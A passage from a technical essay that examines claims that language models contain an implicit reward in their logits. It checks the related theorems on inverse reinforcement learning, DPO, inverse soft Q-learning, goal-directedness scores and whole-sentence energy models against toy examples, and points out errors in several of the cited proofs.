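- The trained model π is close to π* everywhere. The error ε is the largest difference between log π*(a|s) and log π(a|s) over *all* states and tokens.
- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of preferring one response to another is σ(d), where d is the difference in their total rewards and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

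Under these assumptions, the preference probabilities computed from the true reward and from the model's reward differ by at most αHε/2. Each token contributes an error of at most αε, so each response's total is off by at most αHε, apart from a constant that both responses share. The constant cancels in the difference between the two totals, so that difference is off by at most 2αHε. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the preference probability changes by at most αHε/2.

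Two probabilities can't differ by more than one, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 2/(αH). For a response of 1,000 tokens and a temperature of one, ε must be below 0.002. The model must then match the demonstrators' probability for every token to within about 0.2%, after every possible text, including texts that nobody has written. Demonstrations alone can't ensure this, because likelihood training would lead a model that could represent any distribution to give zero probability to texts outside the data. That makes ε infinite if the demonstrators could have written those texts. A real network may generalise well enough to keep ε small, but the equivalence gives no reason to expect it. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that rewards computed from a language model's probabilities tend to generalise worse than those from a dedicated reward model.

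The result also depends heavily on the assumption about preferences. With a temperature of one, this assumption implies that people prefer y to y′ with probability π*(y) / (π*(y) + π*(y′)). In the toy case, people would prefer `aa` to `ab` with probability 2/3 simply because the demonstrators write it twice as often. Theorem 1 therefore shows that if the model's probabilities are close to the demonstrators', then ratios of those probabilities are close too, but it assumes rather than shows that people prefer what demonstrators write more often. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge the practical risk that a model might reward itself for outputs that fit its learned patterns but are false or harmful.

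### Reinforcement learning on the model's own reward

Their most ambitious result, Theorem 2, concerns a new policy trained by reinforcement learning on the extracted reward. It keeps the first three assumptions and adds two more: the true reward for each token lies between 0 and 1, and training finds the exact maximiser of the extracted reward. The theorem bounds how far each policy's expected true reward can fall below the demonstrators':

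- For the original model, the shortfall is at most about 0.71 · H(H + 1)ε.
- For the new policy, it is at most 2αHε.

Li, Xu and colleagues attribute the H² to compounding error, a well-known problem in imitation learning in which a small mistake leads the learner into unfamiliar situations, where it makes more mistakes. They conclude that reinforcement learning removes compounding error, and say the theorem is, to their knowledge, the first proof that reinforcement learning is effective for language models.

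The linear bound is correct because, for any response, the true and extracted total rewards differ by at most αHε, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. If two scores never differ by more than some amount, the response that is best by one score falls short of the best possible value on the other by at most twice that amount.

The quadratic bound is looser than necessary, and its proof contains a slip. Li, Xu and colleagues bound the difference between two distributions by a multiple of their KL divergence, but the standard result, Pinsker's inequality, uses its square root. If log-probabilities never differ by more than ε, the KL divergence is at most ε²/2 per token and Hε²/2 per response. Applying Pinsker's inequality to whole responses then limits the original model's shortfall to H¹·⁵ε/2. With 100 tokens, ε = 0.01 and a temperature of one, the published bound is 71 and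 the corrected one is 5, while the bound for the new policy is 2. Most of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage in this example came from the loose bound. Compounding error is usually severe because nothing limits the learner's mistakes in unfamiliar states, but here ε limits them in every state by definition.

A larger problem is that the new policy maximises reward alone, while the demonstrators it is compared with maximise reward plus entropy. The total extracted reward is α log π(y|x) plus a constant, so the policy that maximises it always returns the model's most probable response.

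In the toy case, suppose the true reward is log 2 for opening with `a`, another log 2 for writing `a` after `a`, and zero otherwise. This reward satisfies the assumptions, and its soft-optimal policy is the likelihood solution from earlier.

| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators, or a perfect copy of them | 0.866 | 1.213 | 2.079 |
| Always `aa` | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |

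The policy that always writes `aa` earns more reward than the demonstrators. It also earns more than a perfect copy of them, which has no errors to correct, so the improvement comes entirely from giving up variety. When the objective includes entropy as well as reward, the demonstrators and their copy score higher than this policy.

In general, if entropy counts, the original model's shortfall is exactly α times the KL divergence Σ π log(π/π*) over whole responses, which is at most αHε. This bound is linear in H without any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning that kept the entropy term at the same temperature would return the original model, which is already soft-optimal for its own reward. Li, Xu and colleagues argue similarly that a second round of training would not help, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward that one would extract from it. With the entropy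 term included, the same argument shows that the first round would not help either.

They can reasonably answer that the demonstrators' variety may be noise, such as slips in arithmetic, and that users may care only about reward. In that case, removing the noise is an improvement. Their proof supports a stronger claim than the one they make, because the new policy is within 2αHε of the best possible policy, whereas a perfect copy of noisy demonstrators is only as good as the demonstrators.

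This answer still depends on the most probable response being a good one. Suppose a model ends its text with probability 0.1 at every step, and otherwise picks one of 90 tokens with equal probability. Its texts average nine tokens, but the most probable single text is the empty one, with probability 0.1. Each one-token text has probability 0.001. Padding every response to the same length doesn't change which one is most probable, because padding has probability one and adds nothing to the score.

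Rafailov and colleagues tested a milder form of this idea on their DPO models, using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. When GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-preferred ones, keeping five partial texts raised the models' win rate by 10–15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate again, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as over-optimising an imperfect reward.

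### Fine-tuning as inverse soft Q-learning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, make a similar case for supervised fine-tuning, with more attention to the reward of each token. They argue that fine-tuning does more than imitate, because it also learns a token-by-token reward that explains the demonstrations. Their starting point is the objective of Garg and colleagues, which on text is

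J(Q) = average of φ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′)) over demonstrated choices − (1 − γ) · average of V(start)

The discount factor γ is below one, and the function φ comes from a penalty on the reward. Li, Vu and colleagues remove both. They set φ(x) = x, which they call a linear conjugate and which means no penalty, and they set γ = 1. The factor 1 − γ appears because Garg and colleagues scale the weights on all time steps to sum to one. Li, Vu and colleagues add up the steps of a finite text instead, so the factor disappears:

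J(Q) = average of Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − average of V(s₁)

The soft values telescope as in step 3 above and leave the sum of Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ), which is the log-likelihood. Maximising J is therefore the same as supervised fine-tuning.

This proof is correct, but the derivation of J(Q) has a gap. Li, Vu and colleagues drop one term because it is zero when the model matches the demonstrations, but the formula has to hold for every Q. Step 1 of the earlier derivation fills the gap because it holds for any reward.

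They then try to show that a good policy guarantees a good reward. They measure policy error by how much the model and the demonstrators differ in how often they reach each pair of text-so-far and next token. For any policy, they consider the reward that best separates the demonstrations from that policy, after subtracting the penalty. The reward error is the distance from this reward to the one at the solution of the inverse problem. If the penalty is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as steeply as (μ/2)r² for some positive μ, they conclude that

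reward error ≤ policy error / μ

Supervised fine-tuning has no penalty by their own proposition, so μ is zero and the bound gives no information. Without a penalty, the reward that best separates the demonstrations from a policy isn't well defined. If the policy differs from the demonstrations, scaling up the reward widens the gap between them without limit, and if it matches them exactly, every reward gives a gap of zero.

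The proof also fails when there is a penalty. Li, Vu and colleagues assume that the policy at the solution matches the demonstrations exactly, which would make the penalty's slope zero there. A strongly convex penalty has zero slope at only one reward, so the solution would be the same whatever the demonstrators wrote. With a penalty on squared reward, that reward would be zero everywhere, and the matching soft-optimal policy would choose tokens at random. But the penalty stops the policy from matching the demonstrations exactly. Measuring policy error against the policy at the solution, instead of against the demonstrators, repairs the proof, but the repaired theorem is about inverse soft Q-learning with a penalty, not supervised fine-tuning.

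For reinforcement learning, Li, Vu and colleagues first consider the log-probability reward, which differs from r only by potential shaping. They recognise that it favours short texts, since an extra token can never raise the total. To counter this, they subtract the log-probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

log π(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

This subtraction is not potential shaping, so it can change which response scores highest. To justify it, they prove that the gain in true reward is at least the gain in the new reward minus 2H times the largest difference between the two rewards on any token, where H is the number of tokens in the text. If the true reward is log π, the difference on a token is the size of log π_half, which is 13.8 for a token with probability one in a million. With a largest difference of 13.8 and a text of 100 tokens, the lower bound is the gain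 in the new reward minus 2,763, which is too low to be useful.

The work on DPO offers a better defence. If reinforcement learning penalises a policy's KL divergence from a reference model with a weight of one, the best policy is proportional to the reference probability times the exponential of the total reward. When the reference is the halfway checkpoint, the best policy for the new reward is exactly the fine-tuned model. The new reward therefore represents what the second half of fine-tuning changed. But reinforcement learning with this penalty would only reproduce the fine-tuned model. The improvements over fine-tuning that Li, Vu and colleagues report come from training with a KL weight of 0.00001, which lets the policy move well beyond the fine-tuned model.

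## The view that the equivalence says nothing about the model

Li, Xu and colleagues present the reward in a model's logits as a discovery about language models. A sceptic can answer that every model has such a reward, including models that learned nothing, so we can't learn anything about a particular model by finding one.

### Every model is soft-optimal for something

The objection rests on the theorem proved earlier by working backwards from the last token. If texts have a maximum length, a policy π that gives every permitted token a positive probability is soft-optimal for its own log-probability reward, with soft value zero in every state. On text there is a shorter proof, which also shows that no other policy does as well. Take any policy p and any state, and let y run over the possible completions of that state. The expected reward plus entropy of p is

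Σ p(y) log π(y) − Σ p(y) log p(y) = −Σ p(y) log (p(y)/π(y))

The right-hand side is minus the KL divergence of p from π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible score is therefore zero, and only π reaches it.

Almost every language model meets the conditions, even one with random weights, because a softmax never outputs exactly zero. The exceptions are models whose sampling rules forbid some tokens, such as keeping only the 50 most probable, and even these meet the conditions if rewards of minus infinity are allowed.

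In the toy case, a model that writes `b` with probability 0.9 at every step is soft-optimal for a reward of log 0.9 for each `b` and log 0.1 for each `a`, even though it fits the demonstrations badly. It gives `bb` probability 0.81 and `aa`, the demonstrators' favourite, probability 0.01. The total log-likelihood of the eight demonstrations is −25.86 under this model, compared with −11.09 under a model that gives both tokens equal probability.

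The table shows the expected reward plus entropy of three policies, using the log-probability reward of each in turn. The equal-probability policy represents both an untrained network, whose outputs are usually close to uniform, and a network trained on endless random tokens.

| Policy | Likelihood solution's reward | Equal-probability policy's reward | `b`-heavy policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
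| Likelihood solution | 0 | −0.17 | −2.02 |
| Equal probabilities | −0.17 | 0 | −1.02 |
| `b`-heavy | −1.35 | −0.74 | 0 |

Each policy scores highest only under its own reward, so the table doesn't show which model learned from the demonstrations.

According to the equivalence, a trained model's reward is the best fit to the demonstrations, which is not true of the `b`-heavy model's reward. But a reward is the best fit exactly when the model gives the demonstrations the highest possible likelihood, so this claim only restates, in terms of rewards, that training succeeded. Without the demonstrations, the remaining claim is that the model is soft-optimal for some reward, which is true of every model.

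Rafailov and colleagues recognized this. After showing that a language model is always optimal for some reward, they immediately asked how to fine-tune it so that the reward agrees with human preferences. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025), which proposes a training method for step-by-step reasoning, repeats this general result as a proposition and makes no further claim for it.

*LC-ERD* (2026) concludes from a proof that logits are soft Q-values that pre-training builds a reward that captures the logical consistency of the data. But the proof uses only the softmax and the likelihood objective, so it would also hold for a model trained on contradictory text. A trained model may well give consistent arguments higher probability than inconsistent ones, but showing this requires testing the model on both kinds.

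### The same result in economics and control

Economists reached a similar result before the work on language models. They use dynamic discrete choice models to study decisions such as when to retire or how long to stay in school. In these models, a person picks the option with the highest sum of immediate utility, the value of the future it leads to, and a random shock that the economist can't see. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) connected this work to machine learning. If the shocks follow a type I extreme value distribution, the person's choice probabilities are a softmax of soft Q-values. If the reward is also a weighted sum of features, a standard estimation method from economics is equivalent to causal-entropy IRL.

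Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, studied how much observed choices reveal about utilities in such models. They proved that if an economist fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future value of one reference option, exactly one set of utilities for the remaining options fits the observed choice probabilities. If the economist fixes these differently, another set fits the same data equally well.

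In the toy case, the rewards that an economist infers depend on what the economist fixes in advance. Suppose `b` is the reference option, with a reward of zero in every state. An observer who assumes that the demonstrators care fully about the future infers a reward of log 2 for opening with `a`, log 2 for `a` after `a`, and zero for `a` after `b`. An observer who assumes that they ignore the future infers log 3, log 2 and zero. Under its own assumption, each set of rewards gives any particular text the same probability as the other set does. The observers differ in how they explain why opening with `a` is three times as likely as opening with `b`. The first attributes part of that preference to the better continuations available after `a`, while the second attributes all of it to the opening token.

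Magnac and Thesmar credit Manski (1993) with the general point that any model of a forward-looking chooser has the same observable behaviour as some model of a chooser who ignores the future. The log-probability reward gives a short-sighted model of this kind, since all its soft values are zero. A reward that fits a writer's choices therefore can't show whether the writer, or a language model, plans ahead. Text generation has both a known final date and an option that stops the process, but Magnac and Thesmar showed that neither is enough to determine the utilities.

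The sceptic's theorem is a special case of the result of Cao and colleagues described earlier, that each choice of value function gives exactly one reward that fits a policy. Setting the value function to zero gives the log-probability reward. Their proof also covers random transitions and discounted processes that never end, and it does not depend on any property of language.

Cao and colleagues also found that requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action, and not on the time, can rule out some behaviour. For example, a machine might have two buttons and return to the same state after every press. If each button always gives the same reward, a soft-optimal user must press them with the same probabilities every time. No such reward fits someone who favours the left button three to one on the first press and is equally likely to press either on the second. For text, the restriction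 rules out nothing, because no state recurs and the reward can therefore differ at every step without depending on time.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) studied causal-entropy IRL that can choose any reward, followed by reinforcement learning on that reward. (They worked with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) They proved that the final policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. The final policy therefore takes the same actions as the expert, with the same probabilities, in every state the expert visits.

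As with text, matching the expert's frequency for every state-action pair already fixes the policy, so maximizing entropy doesn't change it. Inferring a reward from behaviour and then deriving a policy from that reward therefore returns the original behaviour.

Ho and Ermon questioned why someone who only wants to imitate an expert should learn a reward, which takes a lot of computation and doesn't directly give any actions. Their method learns the policy directly. Because exact matching also rules out everything missing from a limited sample, they penalised some rewards more than others, and showed that the choice of penalty determines how the method measures the distance between learner and expert. In their framework, the penalty therefore distinguishes one imitation method from another.

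### Training on the reward returns the same model

As noted earlier, reinforcement learning on a model's reward doesn't change the model if the objective keeps the entropy term at the same temperature. We might expect it to change the model if the reward contained information beyond the model's probabilities.

In a common form of reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, the algorithm samples a text y from the current policy p and gives it the score α log π(y) − α log p(y), where α is the temperature. The first term is the reward and the second is the entropy bonus. At the start p equals π, so every text scores zero and the algorithm doesn't make any text more or less likely. Potential shaping doesn't change this, because it adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt.

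The theorem also bears on a proposal by Li, Xu and colleagues for distillation, the training of a small student model on a larger teacher. They suggest giving the student the teacher's reward so that it learns the teacher's judgement instead of merely copying its outputs. But if the student can represent any policy and keeps the entropy term at the teacher's temperature, its only optimum is an exact copy of the teacher, which is also the result of perfect imitation. If the student is too small to copy the teacher, the two methods can produce different policies, but that difference comes from the training objective and doesn't depend on calling the teacher's log-probabilities a reward.

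### What the word "true" adds

Li, Xu and colleagues assume in both their theorems that the demonstrators' policy is soft-optimal for an unknown true reward. By the theorem above, any demonstrators who give every token nonzero probability satisfy this assumption, with the logarithm of their own probabilities as the reward. The assumption therefore doesn't require them to be competent or to know what they want.

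Suppose the demonstrators are pupils who, asked for 7 × 8, write 54 in 60% of cases and 56 in 30%. They are soft-optimal for a reward that is log 2 higher for 54 than for 56. If this is the true reward, a model that copies the pupils perfectly has an implied reward that is also exactly right. The assumption about preferences then implies that people prefer the wrong answer to the right one two times out of three, and no step in the mathematics reveals the problem.

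Their second theorem excludes some demonstrators because it requires each token's reward to lie between 0 and 1. At a temperature of one, this means no final token can be more than e times as likely as another. The condition limits how strongly demonstrators can prefer one token to another, regardless of whether those preferences are good, and a lower temperature relaxes the limit.

The substantive claim is therefore the further one, that people value what this reward scores highly. That may be true for careful demonstrations but not for careless ones. Li, Xu and colleagues also test their reward on benchmarks of human preference, which is the right kind of evidence because the reward could fail such a test. The equivalence can't provide that evidence because it also holds for the pupils.

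### The reply that a change of variables can be useful

Defenders of the equivalence can accept all this and still find it valuable. Rewriting a problem in other variables adds no facts, but it can make the problem much easier to solve, as logarithms once made multiplication easier.

DPO is the best example. It starts from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty. With a reference model π_ref and a penalty of weight β, Rafailov and colleagues solve that formula for the reward:

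R(x, y) = β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a normalising sum over all possible responses and is impossible to compute in practice. But the Bradley–Terry model of preferences depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The resulting formula for the preference probability contains only the probabilities from the policy and the reference model. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

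This answers the objection that the equivalence is useless, but not the objection that it gives no information about a particular model, because everything DPO learns about human preferences comes from the comparisons. If two groups with opposite tastes supplied the comparisons, the same derivation applied to the same starting model would produce two models with opposite preferences. Blondel and colleagues likewise use their map between rewards and logits to study how well next-token models can approximate models that score whole texts. Their map covers every model in function space, so it is useful for analysis but can't be evidence about what one model has learned.

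### The reply that the reward must be fixed in advance

A stronger reply is to restrict the reward so that the claim can be false. Every model is soft-optimal for some reward, but a given model may not be soft-optimal for a reward that depends only on whether the program it writes runs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a numerical measure.

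"Measuring Goal-Directedness" fixes a class of rewards before looking at the behaviour. The method computes the soft-optimal policies for every reward in the class at every temperature, and picks the one that best predicts what the system does. The score is that policy's average log-probability for the system's choices, minus the average under uniform guessing. In the paper's example, a mouse chooses between left and right, and cheese lies on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19, one that always does so scores log 2, or 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores zero. Multiplying the reward by a nonzero constant does not change the score, because the method also fits the temperature. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the fitted temperature may be negative.

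The next table gives the corresponding scores per text for the toy policies.

| Policy | Fixed reward for each `a` | Fixed reward if the two tokens match | Any reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood solution | 0.144 | 0.032 | 0.173 |
| Equal probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `b`-heavy | 0.736 | 0.222 | 0.736 |

The first two columns are informative. A preference for `a` accounts for about five-sixths of what is predictable in the likelihood solution, and a preference for matching tokens accounts for less than a fifth. The `b`-heavy policy scores highest throughout because a preference against `a` is enough to explain it completely. This also shows that the score does not depend on whether the goal is good.

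The score in the last column is always log 4 minus the policy's entropy. For texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of size K, it would be T log K minus the entropy. So with an unrestricted reward, the score depends only on how predictable the model is.

MacDermott and colleagues note that any measure of goal-directedness needs protection against a reward that overfits the behaviour, and that scoring a language model on its own text would not be very insightful. They therefore let the reward depend on states of the world but not on the system's actions. This works for a mouse in a maze, where many paths lead to the same square, but it fails on text because the state contains every token the model has written. For a language model, the reward has to depend on something coarser than the text, such as a property that many texts share, or on an effect outside the text.

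They also mention penalising complicated rewards. That would count heavily against the log-probability reward of a large model, because writing it down generally requires the whole network. The result would then depend on how one measures complexity.

For a yes-or-no property of the finished text, such as whether a program passes its tests, the score has a simple form. If the property holds for a share m of the model's texts and a share q of texts made of random tokens, the score is

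m log (m/q) + (1 − m) log ((1 − m)/(1 − q))

If one in a million random texts passes and half of the model's programs do, the score is about 6.2. An untrained model that passes as rarely as random text scores zero. The score therefore supports a statement about rewards that is true of a trained model but not of an untrained one.

How much it establishes is less clear. Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that such scores measure how well a chosen formal model fits a system, and can't reveal an objective property of the system. Their main objection is about granularity, since the same behavior can fit both specific and general goals. A mouse that runs through a maze to the cheese might want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and its path fits all three.

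The difficulty also arises with the programs. Suppose every program that passes is also short, and only one random text in ten million is both short and correct. The score for "short and correct" is then about 7.4, higher than the 6.2 for "correct", even though the developers may have cared only about correctness. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a cliff. As they enlarged the region, the score for the actual reward fell, but the score for the best reward in a flexible class stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one described its behavior better.

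MacDermott and colleagues suggest looking inside the network, which might help to choose between such descriptions. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and found that classifiers could not predict from the raw weights which task a network had learned. These networks were linear, so the result is weak evidence about large language models. With language models, researchers can also examine the network's activity as it processes text.

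A better test is to compare behavior in different environments. Cao and colleagues proved that the policies of two agents facing sufficiently different transitions or discount factors either determine a shared reward up to a constant or show that no single reward fits both. This test can therefore show that the claim of a shared reward is false, which the equivalence alone cannot do. But a language model always faces the same transition rule, which appends the chosen token, so ordinary text never provides the second environment.

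Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a high score doesn't show that a system has the goal in question, but that doesn't make the score arbitrary. Once someone has chosen "passes its tests" as the property, whether a model does better on it than random text is a matter of fact. The score can't be used to choose the property, because letting the reward depend on more details of the text never lowers the best score. A reward that can depend on every detail is unrestricted, and can fit any model perfectly.

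## The view that the equivalence is the limit of unrestricted rewards

Before fitting the reward, the early inverse reinforcement learning methods limited what it could depend on. In the taxi model, for example, a route's reward could depend only on 22 counts. On the third reading, these limits separate inverse reinforcement learning from likelihood training, and the two become equivalent when the limits are removed.

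### Rewards built from features

A feature is any number computed from a trajectory, such as miles of motorway or the number of `a`s in a text. Gleave and Toyer explain why matching the demonstrators' average features makes sense. Suppose the demonstrators' true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. A policy's expected reward is then the same weighted sum of its average features, so a policy that matches the demonstrators' averages has the same expected reward as they do, whatever the weights are.

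This guarantee depends on having the right features. In the toy case, a policy that writes `aa` with probability 11/16 and `bb` otherwise matches the demonstrators' average number of `a`s. If only that number matters to them, the policy earns as much reward as they do. If they also value `ab` above `ba`, the guarantee fails, because this policy never writes either.

Now return to the reward that pays θ for each `a`. What follows the first token is worth the same after `a` as after `b`, so it cancels from the first choice, and every token is an `a` with probability e^θ/(e^θ + 1). The best fit sets this to the observed share of `a`s, 11/16, which gives θ = log(11/5). The log-likelihood is

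11 log(11/16) + 5 log(5/16) = −9.937

compared with −9.704 for the unrestricted reward.

The model now fits less well, but it implies that `ab` and `ba` are equally likely whatever θ is, and data could contradict that. The demonstrators wrote `ab` twice and `ba` once, which is no evidence against it, since three texts can't split more evenly than two to one. If 800 demonstrations had the same proportions, `ab` would occur 200 times and `ba` 100 times. If the two texts were equally likely, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in ten million times, so we would have to reject the reward.

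The next table adds features one at a time.

| Reward allowed | Weights to fit | Best log-likelihood | What the model rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | −11.090 | Any text being more likely than another |
| Number of `a`s | 1 | −9.937 | `ab` and `ba` differing in probability; the first token affecting the second |
| `a` in first place, `a` in second place | 2 | −9.791 | The first token affecting the second |
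| The same two, plus a bonus for `aa` | 3 | −9.704 | Nothing |

Three weights are enough to produce every distribution that gives all four texts positive probability, so the unrestricted reward, with its six numbers, fits the demonstrations no better. With three weights, inverse reinforcement learning and likelihood training already have the same solution, and no set of demonstrations could be evidence against the model.

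When a restricted reward fails, the cause is always its list of features, because any policy with positive probabilities satisfies the assumption of soft-optimality.

A restriction also produces predictions about texts that are not among the demonstrations. Suppose the two demonstrations that begin with `b` were missing. Ten of the remaining twelve tokens are `a`s, so the one-weight model predicts that a writer who opens with `b` would continue with `a` five times out of six. Likelihood training in function space gives no prediction for that case, because the demonstrations never reach that state.

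### Whole-sentence language models

Speech researchers applied restricted rewards to text around 2000, though they did not call them rewards. Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu (2001), in *Whole-sentence exponential language models*, gave each sentence s the probability

p(s) = P₀(s) · exp(θ·f(s)) / Z

Here P₀ is an existing model, such as one that predicts each word from the two before it, and f(s) is a list of features of the whole sentence. This is an energy-based model with total reward log P₀(s) + θ·f(s), where only the weights θ are adjustable. As in the taxi model, the best weights make the model's average features equal to those in the data. Among all distributions with those averages, the solution now has the smallest KL divergence from P₀ instead of the highest entropy.

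The motive for whole-sentence models was convenience. *Efficient sampling and feature selection in whole sentence maximum entropy language models* (Chen and Rosenfeld, 1999) argued that word-by-word prediction is poorly suited to expressing properties of a whole sentence. A token-by-token model can represent every distribution that a whole-sentence model defines exactly, by the map from rewards to logits. But a preference for sentences that contain a verb takes only one weight in a whole-sentence model, while in a token-by-token model it would change the next-token probabilities at every point where the verb might still come.

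In *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999) looked for useful features by comparing real text with text generated by a model that predicts each word from the previous two. They ran a shallow parser, which splits sentences into phrases, on both collections and kept the patterns whose frequencies differed significantly. This gave 6,798 features for Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. The features improved prediction and speech recognition only slightly.

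The 2001 results were also modest. According to *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024), adding information about words and syntax reduced perplexity by a relative 1% and the word error rate of speech recognition by a relative 0.4%. (Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per word, so lower is better.) Later models of this type with grammatical features improved perplexity by more than 10%, but did not reduce recognition errors when used alone.

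*A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* gives two reasons for caution about the approach. Training needs samples from the whole-sentence model, which take a lot of computation to obtain, and a gain for the whole sentence may be small per word. For example, if a feature doubled the probability of every real sentence of 20 words, the gain of log 2 in log-probability would be 0.035 per word, and perplexity would fall by only 3.4%. A trained model is easier to use than to train, because a speech recogniser compares candidate transcripts of the same recording and the normalising constant Z cancels.

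A later experiment shows when a good feature helps a lot. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) generated random strings of 30 binary digits and kept those that contained a fixed pattern. They trained an ordinary token-by-token network to maximize the likelihood of these strings. They then multiplied the network's probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of a few features, one of which indicated whether the string contained the pattern, and fitted the weights to the same strings.

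Finally, they trained a new token-by-token network to imitate the product, which avoids computing soft values over all continuations. With 500 training strings, the new network's average negative log-probability on new strings was 0.76 times the original network's, and it produced the pattern more than 200 times as often. With 10,000 strings the ratio was about 0.97, and with 20,000 the new network no longer had an advantage.

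The experimenters knew which feature mattered, but nobody knows this for ordinary language. The result still supports the third reading, because the feature changed what the network learned from few examples and became redundant once the network had enough examples to learn the pattern directly.

Whole-sentence models do not have to restrict the reward. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation* keeps the form of the 2001 model but replaces the weighted features with the output of a neural network that scores the complete text. If the network can represent any function, its score can correct P₀ in any way needed to fit the data, provided P₀ gives every text positive probability. The best fit is then the same one that likelihood training reaches.

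### Penalising rewards instead of restricting them

Another way to limit a reward is to allow every value but penalize large ones. Garg and colleagues' inverse soft Q-learning, which trains a single function Q and derives the reward from it, can include such a penalty.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the method for language models so that the likelihood objective appears as a separate term. They start from a matching problem:

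minimise D(μ_π, μ_E) − λ · H(π)

Here μ_π and μ_E are the occupancy measures of the policy and the demonstrators, with discount factor γ. H(π) is the causal entropy, discounted by the same γ, and λ is the temperature. D measures the mismatch between μ_π and μ_E by the χ² divergence, which is the average of (μ_π/μ_E − 1)² under μ_E. The derivation has four steps.

1. For any number u, (u − 1)² is the maximum over r of r − r²/4 − ur. Applying this to every pair of text and token turns the problem into a contest between a reward and a policy:

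   min over π, max over r: demonstrations' average of (r − r²/4) − (π's average reward + λ · π's entropy)

This is the game described earlier for the endogenous reward, with an added penalty of r²/4. The best r is positive for tokens that the demonstrators choose more often than the policy does and negative for tokens they choose less often.

2. The order of min and max can be exchanged. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the soft-optimal one, which satisfies r − λ log π(a|s) = v(s) − γv(s′), where v is the soft value and s′ is the lengthened text. Averaged over the policy's own texts, the right-hand side telescopes to a multiple of v(start). It telescopes to the same amount over the demonstrations, since they begin from the same prompts. The policy's average can therefore be replaced by the demonstrations' average of r − λ log π.

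3. The two plain r terms cancel, and the task becomes minimising the demonstrations' average of −λ log π + r²/4.

4. Writing r as v(s) + λ log π(a|s) − γv(s′), measuring v in units of λ, and dividing the whole expression by λ gives

   −log π(a|s) + (λ/4) · (v(s) + log π(a|s) − γv(s′))²

Wulfmeier and colleagues print λ instead of λ/4, which only rescales the setting. Their loss for each demonstrated token is therefore

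−log π(a|s) + λ · (v(s) + log π(a|s) − γv(s′))²

When λ is zero, the objective is ordinary likelihood training. The bracket is the implied reward divided by the temperature, because v + log π is the logit, and subtracting the next state's value from the logit gives that reward. So the second term is the squared implied reward, in the same units.

The published derivation misprints the discount γ as the temperature λ in the relation between reward and successive values, in the telescoping identity, and in both formulas that recover r. Read literally, these formulas would make the temperature also control how much the future counts. The derivation also has −r²/4 where it needs +r²/4, which would encourage rewards to grow without limit. The final loss has the correct discount and sign.

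### How much of the penalty the values can remove

Wulfmeier and colleagues describe the second term as favouring policies whose log-probabilities match the difference between successive values. For text, this requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the values can often be adjusted to fit the policy.

In function space, v and π are independent, because a constant added to a state's logits changes only v. Take γ = 1 and any policy, choose a value for the start, and then set

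v(s′) = v(s) + log π(a|s)

for every unfinished text s′. Each text has only one predecessor, so no two of these equations conflict, and the implied reward is zero for every token except the last. A finished text has value zero by definition, so there is nothing left to adjust at the end. The last token therefore carries the whole reward of the text, v(start) + log π(y|x).

If several routes could lead to the same state, as on a road network, each route would require its own value at that state, and in general no single value would work for all of them.

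All the reward can be moved to the last token, but this does not usually give the smallest penalty. The table compares three choices of values for the likelihood solution in the toy case, all of which describe the same policy. The last column gives the sum of squared rewards, averaged over the demonstrations.

| Choice of values | First token: `a`, `b` | After `a`: `a`, `b` | After `b`: `a`, `b` | Penalty per text |
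|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere (log-probability reward) | −0.29, −1.39 | −0.41, −1.10 | −0.69, −0.69 | 1.047 |
| All reward on the last token | 0, 0 | 0.52, −0.17 | −0.87, −0.87 | 0.330 |
| Smallest penalty | 0.14, −0.43 | 0.38, −0.32 | −0.43, −0.43 | 0.205 |

The second row uses the best possible starting value, 1.213, which is also the entropy of the texts. The third row has the same starting value but spreads the reward over both tokens, which lowers the sum of squares. For example, `ba` has a total reward of −0.87 in both rows, but the sum of squares for two rewards of −0.43 is about half that for a single reward of −0.87.

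The likelihood term has the same value for all of these rows, since they differ only by potential shaping. The penalty makes one of them the unique answer, but the demonstrations provide no evidence for that choice. Penalizing absolute rewards instead of squared ones could select a different row for the same texts.

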